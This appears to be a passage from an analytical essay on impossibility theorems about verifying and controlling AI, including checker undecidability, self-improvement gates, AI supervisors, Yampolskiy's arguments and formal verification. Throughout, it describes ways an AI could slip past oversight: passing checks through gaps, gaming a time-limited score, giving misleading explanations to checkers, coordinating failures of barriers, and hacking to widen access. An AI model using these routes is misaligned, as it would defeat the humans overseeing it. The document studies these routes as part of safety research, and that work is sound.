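For any sound checker for the rule about the safe, we can write a program q that searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and opens the safe if it finds one. A standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the checker accepted a certificate for q, then q would find it and open the safe, and the checker would have approved an unsafe program. A sound checker never does that, so q searches forever and never opens the safe. It is therefore a safe program that the checker can't approve.

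The program q consists of a copy of the checker and a fixed amount of extra code. A checker n bits long therefore misses a safe program of about n bits. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the extra code was 938 to 949 characters long. None of the checkers approved its q, and no q opened the safe within 100,000 steps. Adding q to the rulebook as a special case fixes only that omission, because the enlarged rulebook misses another safe program.

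A person who trusts the checker can follow this argument and conclude that q is safe, although the checker can't. Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan, whom Pérez-Acle cites, generalise the point to an AI system that never makes a false claim but may decline to answer. If people can assume that the system is truthful, they can solve some problems, with proof, that it can't. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that such a system can't be general AI. This follows only if general AI must match people on every problem, including problems constructed from the system's own code. Real systems can do most kinds of intellectual work without meeting that standard. People wouldn't meet it either, because nobody can correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no to this question?"

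Since real programs run under time limits, the gatekeeper could ask only whether a program will open the safe within its first T steps. This question is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster. He writes a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the checker approves it and does nothing if the checker rejects it. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act within T steps, the checker's verdict is wrong in both cases, so a checker that is always right must take roughly T steps.

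He tried this on eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker ran the program for the full limit and was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time about the programs written against them. These seven included one that ran the program for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, and one that flipped a coin.

This result applies to real systems better than the unlimited versions do, because it does not assume infinite memory. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so in principle a checker could run it until a state repeats. With only 100 bits, this could take about 10³⁰ steps, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. But the result covers only checkers that always give a verdict and are right about every program, so a checker that sometimes declines to answer may be fast. Running an AI agent in advance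 for a week would also require a copy of the websites and people it would deal with that week, a difficulty that Pérez-Acle's model leaves out.

### What a gatekeeper can still promise

The gatekeeper doesn't need to classify every program. Let O be the programs it is obliged to admit and P all the programs that are permitted. It needs a list A that it can check, such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The list then contains everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse. It may leave out harmless programs that nobody has a right to have admitted. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that must always reach a verdict can meet its obligations if and only if there is such a list and a procedure that can always decide whether a program is on it. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting indefinitely, a confirmable list is enough.

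The Linux operating system already uses one such list. Its verifier for small extension programs, called eBPF programs, admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. People could also use lists like this to sort whole AI systems.

The list excludes some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle measured how many by examining every possible machine of a simple type. The crudest list includes only machines that contain no forbidden action. It included 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five. A better list is possible for these small machines because a computer can classify all of them exactly. For a large AI system, people would have to decide how many useful but unproven programs to reject.

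### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle also tested how often running a program for a fixed number of steps fails to reveal that it is unsafe. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and checked whether each performed the forbidden action. Of these, 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2 percent, one of 16 steps missed 2.9 percent, and one of 32 steps missed 0.2 percent. Across the whole collection, a test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

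Longer tests did not remove every kind of error. When he tested whether programs kept a secret, between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of the compliant programs failed, depending on program length, and running them for longer made no difference. In the long runs he examined, each of these programs published the same endless sequence whichever secret it held, but at a speed that depended on the secret, so whenever the test stopped, one run was ahead of the other and the outputs looked different.

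Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". His simulations are good evidence against treating undecidability as an everyday obstacle, but he accepts that they are weaker evidence about AI, because nobody deploys random strings of instructions. A developer who keeps changing an agent until it passes a check is selecting for programs that pass, and some may pass because the check has a gap, even if no one intends this. The resulting programs will fall somewhere between his random programs and the ones he wrote to defeat a particular checker, but his simulations don't show where.

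### Systems that change themselves

Selecting for whatever passes is most dangerous when an AI system proposes changes to itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent p that proposes a replacement q, and an automated gate that must accept or reject q. The paper uses a very simple standard of quality. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate should accept q exactly when q scores higher than p.

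Let p score 0, and let q be a program that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0, and if the gate rejects, q outputs 1. The replacement is an improvement only if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Moser and colleagues show that an easier task is also impossible. If the gate only has to pick one improvement from any stream of proposals that contains one, someone can still construct a stream on which it fails. A gate that makes random choices also fails if it has to be right at least two times in three on every proposal. Moser and colleagues have checked their main theorems in the proof language Lean.

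These proofs assume that any program may be proposed, including one that contains the gate or can predict it exactly. An AI system working on its developer's own code might well be able to read the gate. The theorem still holds if the gate is kept secret, because such a program exists whether or not anyone finds it, but secrecy could make the program much harder to find.

Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting the gate's task. If the gate considers a fixed number of proposals and runs each for a fixed time, it can reliably find one that scores better within that time, if there is one. The guarantee covers only this time-limited score, and they construct a series of updates in which that score rises at every step while the true score falls. For example, an agent judged on its first hour of work could do better in that hour with each update by making all its later work worse.

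In the July 2026 version of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no procedure can determine in general whether a change will leave a safe system safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of preserving safety instead of to safety itself. A later version is titled *Algorithmic unverifiability of safety for fixed and recursively self-improving systems*.

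The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support his inference that no algorithm can predict whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe, unless its behaviour has stopped changing. In his own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer only the input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so a one-line program could correctly predict the outcome for any program known to be safe. The question in his theorem is undecidable only because he also counts a program as preserved if it was unsafe and remains so. Deciding which programs are preserved then amounts to deciding which are unsafe now.

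A different update does produce the difficulty he describes. Suppose a program is safe if it answers request 0, and the updated version must finish handling request 1 before it answers request 0. Take a program that answers request 0 at once and runs T when it receives request 1. It is clearly safe before the update. After the update, it will answer request 0 only if T stops, and no procedure can determine for every T whether it stops.

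So whether people can predict that safety will survive depends on the rule for making changes, and a developer may be able to choose that rule. If an agent can rewrite its own weights but not the separate program that controls its access to files, a proof about file access can survive any number of rewrites, even if the agent's behaviour keeps changing in every other respect. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that restricting a system to a small set of permitted changes avoids his theorem, and thinks the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement as a result. But he is wrong to say that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its certificate.

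A developer who gives up certainty has to consider how errors accumulate. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that screens an endless series of changes. The gate's chances of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total, and its chances of accepting a good one must add up to infinity. A constant error rate fails the first condition. If a gate wrongly accepts 1 percent of unsafe changes, and its errors are independent, it has about a 37 percent chance of stopping all of the first 100 unsafe proposals and less than a 1 percent chance of stopping all of the first 500. If its error rate instead falls from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, the chance that it never accepts an unsafe change stays above one half. But the gate has to become stricter without also rejecting nearly all the good changes. Real projects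 make a finite number of changes, so they need not meet these conditions, but a developer planning 500 changes should still calculate the chance that the gate stops every unsafe one.

### Supervision by other AI systems

If a simple gate isn't good enough, a developer might use a second general AI to supervise the first. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this only moves the problem to the supervisor, which must also be general to verify everything the first system might do. The developer then faces the same question about whether the supervisor will keep working correctly as it changes. A third system could supervise the second, but there would always be a top system that no other system certifies.

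His proof assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but developers don't have to allow that. They can freeze the supervisor's weights and examine that version for as long as they like. A supervisor also doesn't always need to match the system it supervises. If an agent has to supply a mathematical proof that its next change is safe, a short, fixed program can check the proof line by line, even if finding it took great ingenuity. Gumbau Mezquita also discusses this method and points out that the agent couldn't make safe changes whose proofs were too complex.

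He objects to weaker supervisors because, he argues, some violation will always escape them. In his construction, a system behaves correctly on the finite set of inputs that the supervisor examines and incorrectly on the others. This works against any supervisor that judges only by behaviour, but not necessarily against one that reads the program and finds the part that treats the examined inputs differently. Supervisors of neural networks still depend heavily on behaviour because researchers can only partly read the weights. The objection therefore applies more strongly to present AI systems than to programs that people write by hand.

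### Too many cases to check

Even when a question is decidable, there may be too many cases to check. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete. In such problems, one counterexample proves the answer is no, but proving it is yes may require ruling out every possible counterexample. Yao takes a logical formula with yes-or-no variables and constructs a system that is safe only if the formula is true for every combination of their values. There are 8 combinations for 3 variables and about 10³⁰ for 100. Computer scientists generally believe that no method can solve all such problems quickly, but this is unproven.

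This result does apply to finite systems. It assumes that the AI's design is flexible enough to represent any such formula, and that the verifier must handle every system with that design. A developer needs to verify only one system, which may be much easier to check than the hardest possible one.

Yao also claims that tolerating a few errors doesn't help, but the theorem covers only tolerances too small to allow any errors at all. If the inputs are m equally likely yes-or-no values, an imperfect system has an error rate of at least one in 2^m, so the theorem applies only to tolerances below that limit. Yao suggests that society will demand an error rate of one in a billion from powerful systems, and places this inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But the limit falls as the number of values grows. With 30 or more values, 2^m is more than a billion, so a tolerance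 of one in a billion is too large for the theorem to apply.

Another of Yao's theorems states that safe systems occupy zero volume among all possible systems, so a random choice would never find one. As support, Yao reports an experiment in which 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen systems of a simpler type (0.372 percent) met a safety threshold, but a set of zero volume would have yielded none.

Yao's defence of worst-case analysis is more persuasive than these theorems. A capable AI system with the wrong goals would search for the unusual cases in which its safeguards fail, so results about average cases would provide little reassurance. Pérez-Acle's simulations are consistent with this. Random programs almost never escaped a reasonably long test, while programs written to defeat a checker succeeded against every checker except the one that ran them for the full time limit. But Yao's argument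 depends on an AI system having such goals and being able to find the gaps, and no theorem about programs in general can show that a particular system meets these conditions.

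## Arguments that a more intelligent system cannot be controlled at all

Despite undecidability, developers can still choose to build a system that they can check. Several writers, especially Yampolskiy, argue that this option doesn't help once a system is more intelligent than the people in charge of it. He collected his arguments in a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. The publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, reports his conclusion that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it.

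### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy's shortest proof concerns explicit control, or literal obedience. Somebody gives an explicitly controlled system the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has also gone against an order. The system therefore always fails to obey some order, so nobody can have complete explicit control of it. Yampolskiy modelled the proof on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which uses a mathematical statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof". Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* repeats the argument and concludes that the structure of explicit control is itself flawed.

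Let S(o) be the set of actions that would fulfil an order o. For "Stop the car!", S(o) contains every way of stopping the car. A sensible definition of explicit control requires the system to choose an action from S(o) whenever there is one. But an action would belong to S("Disobey!") exactly when it did not belong to it, so no such set exists and the system has nothing to choose from. Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from an impossible order such as "Draw a four-sided triangle", because only "Disobey!" turns obedience into disobedience. This difference doesn't matter for control, because in both cases the fault lies in the order, and the system may still obey every consistent order.

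The same reasoning would prove that a sergeant cannot control a soldier. Yampolskiy conceded much of this in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey he wrote with Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb. They note that the proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even to a person's control of himself. They list it as proved only "under degenerate conditions".

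Contradictions between separate orders do matter in practice. If an agent is told to finish moving a database tonight and is later told to leave the database alone, it can't do both. Its developer should decide beforehand whether it will stop, ask, or follow the later order.

### Safety against control

In a broader argument, Yampolskiy considers all four of his types of control and concludes that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." Explicit control is not safe because people may give harmful orders. Under delegated control, the machine decides, so people are not in control. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes and guarantee neither safety nor human control.

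Yampolskiy doubts that delegated control would protect people. Yudkowsky proposes that an advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". Yampolskiy objects that such an AI would be following the wishes of people who don't exist, and that present people might reject those wishes. He also quotes a story by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in which a benevolent superintelligence reasons that nobody suffers from not existing and decides that non-existence is best for all future conscious beings.

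This is a good reason not to mistake a benevolent system for a controllable one, but the general conclusion doesn't follow. If people in control can do harm, control doesn't guarantee safety, but it may still be possible to have more of both. For example, a lift takes passengers to any floor they choose but won't move with its doors open. This restriction makes them much safer and removes only an option that hardly any of them wanted.

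Yampolskiy illustrates the trade-off with curves that show autonomy rising and control falling as a system becomes more capable, but he did not derive them from an equation or from measurements. He also calls more autonomy "synonymous with" less safety, which assumes part of what he needs to prove. He accepts that people could give up some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, by Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen, summarised the paper on the forum LessWrong. One reader objected that the summary discussed two extremes and dismissed everything in between. Another, Linda Linsefors, thought it highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold the paper's survey of impossibility results from other fields.

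*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related trade-off for an agent that maximises a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people really want. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the real goal. But if a constraint keeps the agent close to the policies people would have chosen without the proxy, the same imperfect proxy can improve on present performance. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law.

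Wiener's bottle factory fits the pattern because it does more damage the better it is at making bottles. But this trade-off is between capability and safety, and the theorem applies to agents that maximise a proxy. Developers can limit an agent's capability or build something other than a maximiser.

### Predicting a better player

In *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable*, a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview about his book, Yampolskiy used chess to argue that people can't predict the decisions of a superintelligence. Anyone who could predict every move of a stronger player would play just as well, so that player would not be stronger. If control requires prediction, people can't control a superintelligence either.

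The argument is right that a beginner can't predict a strong chess engine's individual moves, but she can confidently predict that it will win. She can also predict, without any skill at chess, that it won't move the pieces on the next table, because it has no way to reach them. Control mostly depends on predicting limits like this. Engineers who supervise a software repair agent don't have to guess its next line of code if they know that it can't write outside one repository.

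Yampolskiy's partial answer is that people may know a system's final goal without knowing how it will get there, and on the way it may do damage that they would never have accepted. The rules of chess restrict how a player can win, but nobody has written a complete set of rules for the world. So predicting that the system will reach its goal is little comfort unless something also restricts its methods. The chess argument doesn't settle whether people can enforce such restrictions. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the proof of unpredictability leaves room for imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful.

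A more technical version of the argument uses a theorem by Conant and Ashby, which they summarised as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy argues that people can't model a superintelligence and therefore can't regulate it. But as Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, the theorem concerns the simplest of the *optimal* regulators. A regulator can be good enough without being optimal. For example, a fuse protects a house from faults in a washing machine without any model of how the machine works.

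Yampolskiy also cites Touchette and Lloyd's proof that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system can reduce uncertainty about the system's state by at most one bit more than the controller could achieve without observing it. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in any of eight states, which is three bits of uncertainty. If no action reduces that uncertainty without observation, an overseer who learns one bit can remove at most one, leaving as much uncertainty as four equally likely states. But a reset that puts the agent in the same state wherever it started removes all three bits without any observation. People who understand little about an agent will therefore struggle to steer it, though they may still be able to reset it.

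### Controllers less capable than the system

Yampolskiy and colleagues state as a general rule that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. Writers who share this view often mention tigers, which people control by being cleverer rather than stronger. If the rule is true, adding a more capable AI as a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, as Gumbau Mezquita argued, because people would then have to control the supervisor. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, notes that an AI that switches on a more powerful AI faces the same difficulty as its makers did. An AI that knew it couldn't control its successor might therefore decide not to build one.

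A conflict of interest can also prevent perfect control, even between equally intelligent agents. Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch a proof about a self-interested agent that somebody copies by accident. The copies are equally intelligent, but neither can perfectly control the other because each wants the same scarce resource for itself.

Infants don't control their parents, though they seem to be a counterexample to the rule because they get far more capable adults to feed and carry them at all hours. An infant can't refuse a vaccination, for example. Its parents look after it because they care about it, so it is protected without being in charge, like the passenger whose car takes her to the gym. This shows that a capable being can be safe for a weaker one, which supports the case for alignment more than the case for control.

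Institutions are a better counterexample. Hospital managers who can't perform surgery still decide which operations the hospital offers and how much surgeons may spend. They can compare patients' death rates, ask another surgeon for an opinion, and suspend a surgeon they no longer trust.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) contains a simple model of this kind of authority. The best action for the person in charge is a number, θ, which the AI can see and she can't. The AI prefers to go further, to θ + 0.25, so she forbids any action above 0.7. This cap might represent a spending limit or a restriction on tools. If θ is 0.3, the AI chooses 0.55, and the cap makes no difference. If θ is 0.6, the AI would choose 0.85 but is limited to 0.7, so the cap reduces the excess from 0.25 to 0.1. She gets this benefit without knowing θ. The drawback is that when θ is 0.9, the cap stops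 the AI from doing as much as she would want.

The model applies only if the cap holds. Managers also rely on experts to explain their decisions, and a large difference in ability is more dangerous there. Any explanation simpler than the full computation leaves something out, and many such explanations will fit the same decision. Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that a dishonest decision-maker can pick one that sounds innocent, and that it gains more from doing so the better it understands whoever checks it. Surgeons are restrained by colleagues who are about as skilled as they are and by the risk of losing their licences. A superintelligence might face no comparable restraints, so the success of hospital managers is weak evidence about how people would fare with one.

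Designers decide an AI system's goals, as Everitt and Hutter point out in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, and this gives AI developers one advantage that hospital managers lack. Everitt and Hutter still accept that controlling a far more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape. With a neural network, the advantage is only partial, because developers train the goals into it and can't simply write them down.

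Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, disputes the assumption that intelligence by itself brings power. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, scores an agent from 0 to 1 on its intelligence (I), its relevant knowledge (K), and the range of actions open to it (C). The agent's impact on the world is then

IKC + KC + C = C(1 + K + IK).

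Halving C halves the impact. Raising I from 0 to 1 only increases the impact from 2C to 3C, even if the agent has all the knowledge it needs. An agent that cannot act has no impact, however intelligent it is.

Luuk chose this formula to satisfy some plausible principles, not to fit measurements, so the exact numbers mean little. The formula also treats C as given, while the main fear is that an intelligent agent will use its intelligence to increase C, for example by hacking. OpenAI's Astra can already hack. Luuk counts hacking as a gain in C and proposes to prevent it with tight permissions, well-kept secrets and compulsory authorisation.

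Luuk also simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. With probability β, an agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive. Its chance of a productive choice is therefore β + (1 − β)r. Compare a very intelligent agent (β = 0.9) with an ordinary one (β = 0.1):

- If half the hypotheses are productive, the chances are 0.95 and 0.55, so the intelligent agent is about 1.7 times as fast.
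- If only one in 100 is productive, the chances are 0.901 and 0.109, and it is about 8.3 times as fast.

The intelligent agent's advantage can never exceed 0.9/0.1 = 9. Slow tests held back even an agent that always chose perfectly. It needed 9.4 units of time in a simulated digital domain and 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long. Requiring authorisation at some steps reduced the intelligent agent's advantage in the digital domain from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

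The limit of 9 follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence as choosing well from a fixed pool. A real superintelligence might think of new hypotheses or invent faster tests. Luuk accepts that the protection is weakest in purely digital domains, which include the software work AI agents already do.

### Perfect security and partial safety

Yampolskiy sometimes compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. In outline, they reconstruct his argument as follows:

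1. Guaranteeing permanent safety would be like writing the most complex software ever with no bugs, and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more.
2. Nobody has ever done this with complex software. (He left this premise unstated.)
3. AI systems will keep learning and eventually modify themselves, and they will meet malicious people. Formal verification can't provide complete certainty about such systems.
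4. After an existential catastrophe, there is no second chance.
5. Permanent control is therefore impossible.

Koçak and colleagues compare this with the views of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who appeared on the same podcast. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually and countermeasures to keep up with threats. For example, a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks spam. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from failures.

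The comparison with perpetual motion is misleading because perpetual motion would break a law of physics, and no such law forbids reliable software. Most bugs are also harmless, so safety depends on the probability of a catastrophic failure and how it changes over time. As with a gate that screens endless self-modifications, a constant risk makes failure almost certain eventually, but a risk that falls fast enough does not. Even a constant risk of one in a million per year leaves a 99.99 percent chance of getting through a century without a catastrophic failure.

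So not every security system is bound to fail eventually. With AI, however, the risk might rise over time, because a more capable system would be better at finding gaps. Adding barriers may also help less than it seems. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in 100 will all fail together only one time in a million, but an agent looking for a way through all three could make their failures coincide.

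Gus Docker, the host of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, told Yampolskiy that people act on uncertain predictions in every field, including investment. Yampolskiy answered that an investor might accept a 20 percent chance of losing his money, but that even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is different. He wants "basically 100% safety", which he admits is unattainable. He said that he has no right to accept such a risk for 8 billion people, who can't give meaningful consent to a system that nobody can predict or explain.

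The point about consent is serious and would still apply if control were likely to succeed. But no engineering provides certainty, so if control requires certainty, it is impossible however intelligent the system is. Docker suggested separating the proofs from the moral question of how much risk to accept. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk needs to know whether engineers can achieve that and show that they have, which a proof that certainty is impossible doesn't establish.

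Yampolskiy is inconsistent about how much safety is enough. He writes in his paper that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety", but the summary he wrote with colleagues calls making AI safer in proportion to people's efforts "a lot better than doing nothing". Haider defines complete control as fully predicting a system's actions and having it obey safety requirements in every possible scenario. He argues that this is impossible and recommends managing the risk and accepting a small error rate.

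### AI that maintains itself

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen's argument would apply even to a well-meaning AI. They define general AI as machinery that learns and also maintains and replaces its own parts without people. Since parts wear out, the machinery would have to run the mines, chemical works and factories that supply new ones. Its parts and programs would vary, and those whose side effects happened to help them survive and multiply would become more common. The conditions that suit them differ from those people need. For example, chip production involves temperatures above 1,400°C, and finished hardware can withstand conditions that would kill a person.

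Landry and Ellen also argue that any control system built into the machinery could detect, predict and correct at most a small part of the machinery's effects on the world. They conclude that the environment would gradually change until people could no longer live in it. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

One reply is that a sufficiently capable AI that cared about people would notice the drift and prevent it, if necessary by shutting itself down. Ellen answers that this assumes the kind of control he considers impossible, because the AI would have to track and correct effects too complex for it to model. But an AI that can't control most of its effects might still control the ones that matter for human survival, such as the temperature and composition of the air, which are fairly easy to measure. Ellen recognises that the question is whether more control is possible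 than is necessary, and he has not shown that the possible control falls short. Selection also requires differences that parts pass on to their replacements, and a factory that copies a fixed design and checks every copy would leave few of these.

The idea of harmful drift isn't absurd, though. Human industry has changed the climate without anyone intending it, and measuring the change has not been enough to stop it. But the argument applies only to machinery that no longer depends on people. As long as people run the mines and chip factories, they can stop supplying it with parts.

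### How to read an impossibility theorem

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the impossibility theorems that they consider relevant to AI into five categories, according to what causes the limit.

| Category | Cause of the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A finite method of proof can't settle every case. | Rice's theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same observations. | A person's behaviour doesn't reveal what she wants, because it fits many combinations of desires and mistakes. |
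| Induction | Limited experience fits many possible explanations. | Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well. |
| Trade-offs | No option is best in every respect. | Arrow's theorem: no voting method has every property that people would want. |
| Intractability | An answer exists, but finding it takes too much time or memory. | Some functions are exponentially hard for a neural network with a single hidden layer. |

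Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems are too specific to be widely useful, or rest on hidden assumptions. The result about learning methods, for example, no longer holds when the problems share some structure, as real problems usually do. The claim that nobody can explain an advanced AI's decisions depends on defining an explanation as a mathematical proof, although people accept much looser explanations from each other. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results, which they consider the most damaging for AI safety, rule out only 100 percent guarantees, so probabilistic guarantees remain possible. They do not settle how high the probability should be.

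In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky distinguished between "impossible" in the sense of a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "impossible" in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that." He said that he had only ever used the word in the second sense. A real proof, he said, could show, for instance, that no AI can modify itself many times while people know, with a low total probability of failure, that its aims remain stable. Proving that certainty is impossible would not be enough, because the proof would also have to rule out methods with a small chance of failure. Yudkowsky's pessimism was largely about time, since he thought that people would probably solve the problem if they had 200 years and no penalty for mistakes.

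Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doesn't think the lack of a solution is strong evidence that there is none. In his view, researchers usually either solve a clearly stated problem about algorithms within ten years or prove it impossible, and early failures reveal little about which will happen. He adds that a proof of impossibility would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems.

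In *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton (2009) advises looking carefully at methods outside X when someone proves that no method of type X can solve a problem. For example, nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but two marks on the ruler make it possible. Lipton also recalls an early proof that no chemical rocket could reach orbit. It used correct physics but assumed that the rocket's mass stays constant, whereas a real rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel.

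Lipton's advice applies equally to proofs that a system is safe, since they are proofs that something can't happen. In 1984, Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard designed a method for exchanging secret keys that relied on the laws of quantum mechanics for its security. Their proof did not account for light sources that occasionally emit several photons instead of one, which an eavesdropper can exploit. A developer who proves that an AI agent can't leave its test environment has to ask what the proof assumes about the environment, and whether the agent could make any of those assumptions false.

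## Proving that one particular system stays within limits

Engineers can prove that a system stays within limits if it is simple enough or they design it with the proof in mind. Sometimes they can do this without proving anything about the AI itself. For example, they might prove that the barrier around the software repair agent never lets it change a file outside its repository.

### From tic-tac-toe to an operating-system kernel

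Suppose a tic-tac-toe program always moves first and always makes the same move in the same position. The opponent has eight squares to choose from on the first turn, then six, four and two, so there are at most 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 384 possible games. A computer can play them all in a moment. If the program makes no illegal moves and loses none of these games, that proves it will never do either. The proof covers every move an opponent could make, so it needs no assumption about the opponent's skill.

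Larger programs have too many cases to run, so engineers reason about the code instead. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must and must not do. A well-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls which parts of a computer's memory and which devices other programs may use. In *seL4*, Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009) reported a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that other projects could reuse. A computer checked every step. Klein and colleagues had to assume that the hardware and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly.

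Nora Ammann (2026) writes in *Safeguarded AI* that, in an American military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a manned helicopter.

A developer could run the repair agent on such a kernel and give it access to only one repository. The proof would then hold whatever the agent tried. The developer would also have to verify the programs that handle files, because seL4 doesn't do this itself. The hardware could also leave the system vulnerable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

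### What guaranteed safe AI requires

Dalrymple and colleagues want to give AI systems that act in the world a similar kind of assurance, which they call guaranteed safe AI. They divide it into three parts and rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety each version would provide.

| Part | What it must supply | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | What would happen in the world after each output of the AI, and how uncertain this is | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that provably agrees with the laws of physics |
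| Safety specification | Which of those effects are acceptable | Rules in ordinary language that another AI interprets | Formal rules, written by people, that cover safety comprehensively |
| Verifier | A quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | A standard set of tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The proof about the seL4 kernel didn't need a model of the outside world, because it covered only what the kernel does inside the computer. Proving that a command to open a valve is harmless would require such a model, because the effect depends on what is behind the valve.

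The world model has to handle events with known odds, such as the roll of a fair die, and the many events whose odds are unknown, such as another person's next decision. When the odds are unknown, the model can list everything the person might do, and the verifier must show that the AI's plan is safe in every case. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls a model a sound overapproximation if it allows for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for things that couldn't. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without being exact.

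The guarantee may be a proof that a violation is impossible or that its probability is below some bound. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a proof that an estimate of the risk will approach a correct bound if the computer runs for long enough. This last guarantee is much weaker, because the estimate may still be badly wrong when the developer has to decide.

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each action the AI proposes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. Checking that a move is legal is also easier than working out why a strong program played it.

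### An action that needs a proof

Imagine an AI system that runs the pump for a water tank. The specification says that the tank must never hold more than 100 litres. The pump starts only when a small checking program has received a plan and a valid proof that the plan will respect the limit. The world model makes three assumptions:

- The gauge is accurate to within 1 litre.
- The pump never delivers more water than the AI orders.
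- Rain adds between 0 and 2 litres a minute.

The gauge reads 70 litres, and the AI asks to pump 3 litres a minute for five minutes. The tank holds at most 71 litres at the start, and the level rises by at most 3 + 2 = 5 litres a minute. The tank therefore holds at most 71 + 5t litres after t minutes, or 96 litres after five, so the checker starts the pump. If the AI had asked for 4 litres a minute, the tank could have reached 71 + 6 × 5 = 101 litres, and the checker would have refused. In dry weather that plan would have left only about 90 litres in the tank, so the checker sometimes rejects plans that would have done no harm.

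The tank also has to stay within the limit after the plan ends. If the pump stops at 96 litres and the rain continues, the tank could go over the limit after two minutes. So the tank needs a drain that removes at least 3 litres a minute, and the checker opens it unless a new plan arrives with a proof. With the drain open, the level falls by at least 1 litre a minute. Ammann describes a general design of this kind, in which an advanced controller may do anything as long as a simpler controller can still make the system safe afterwards.

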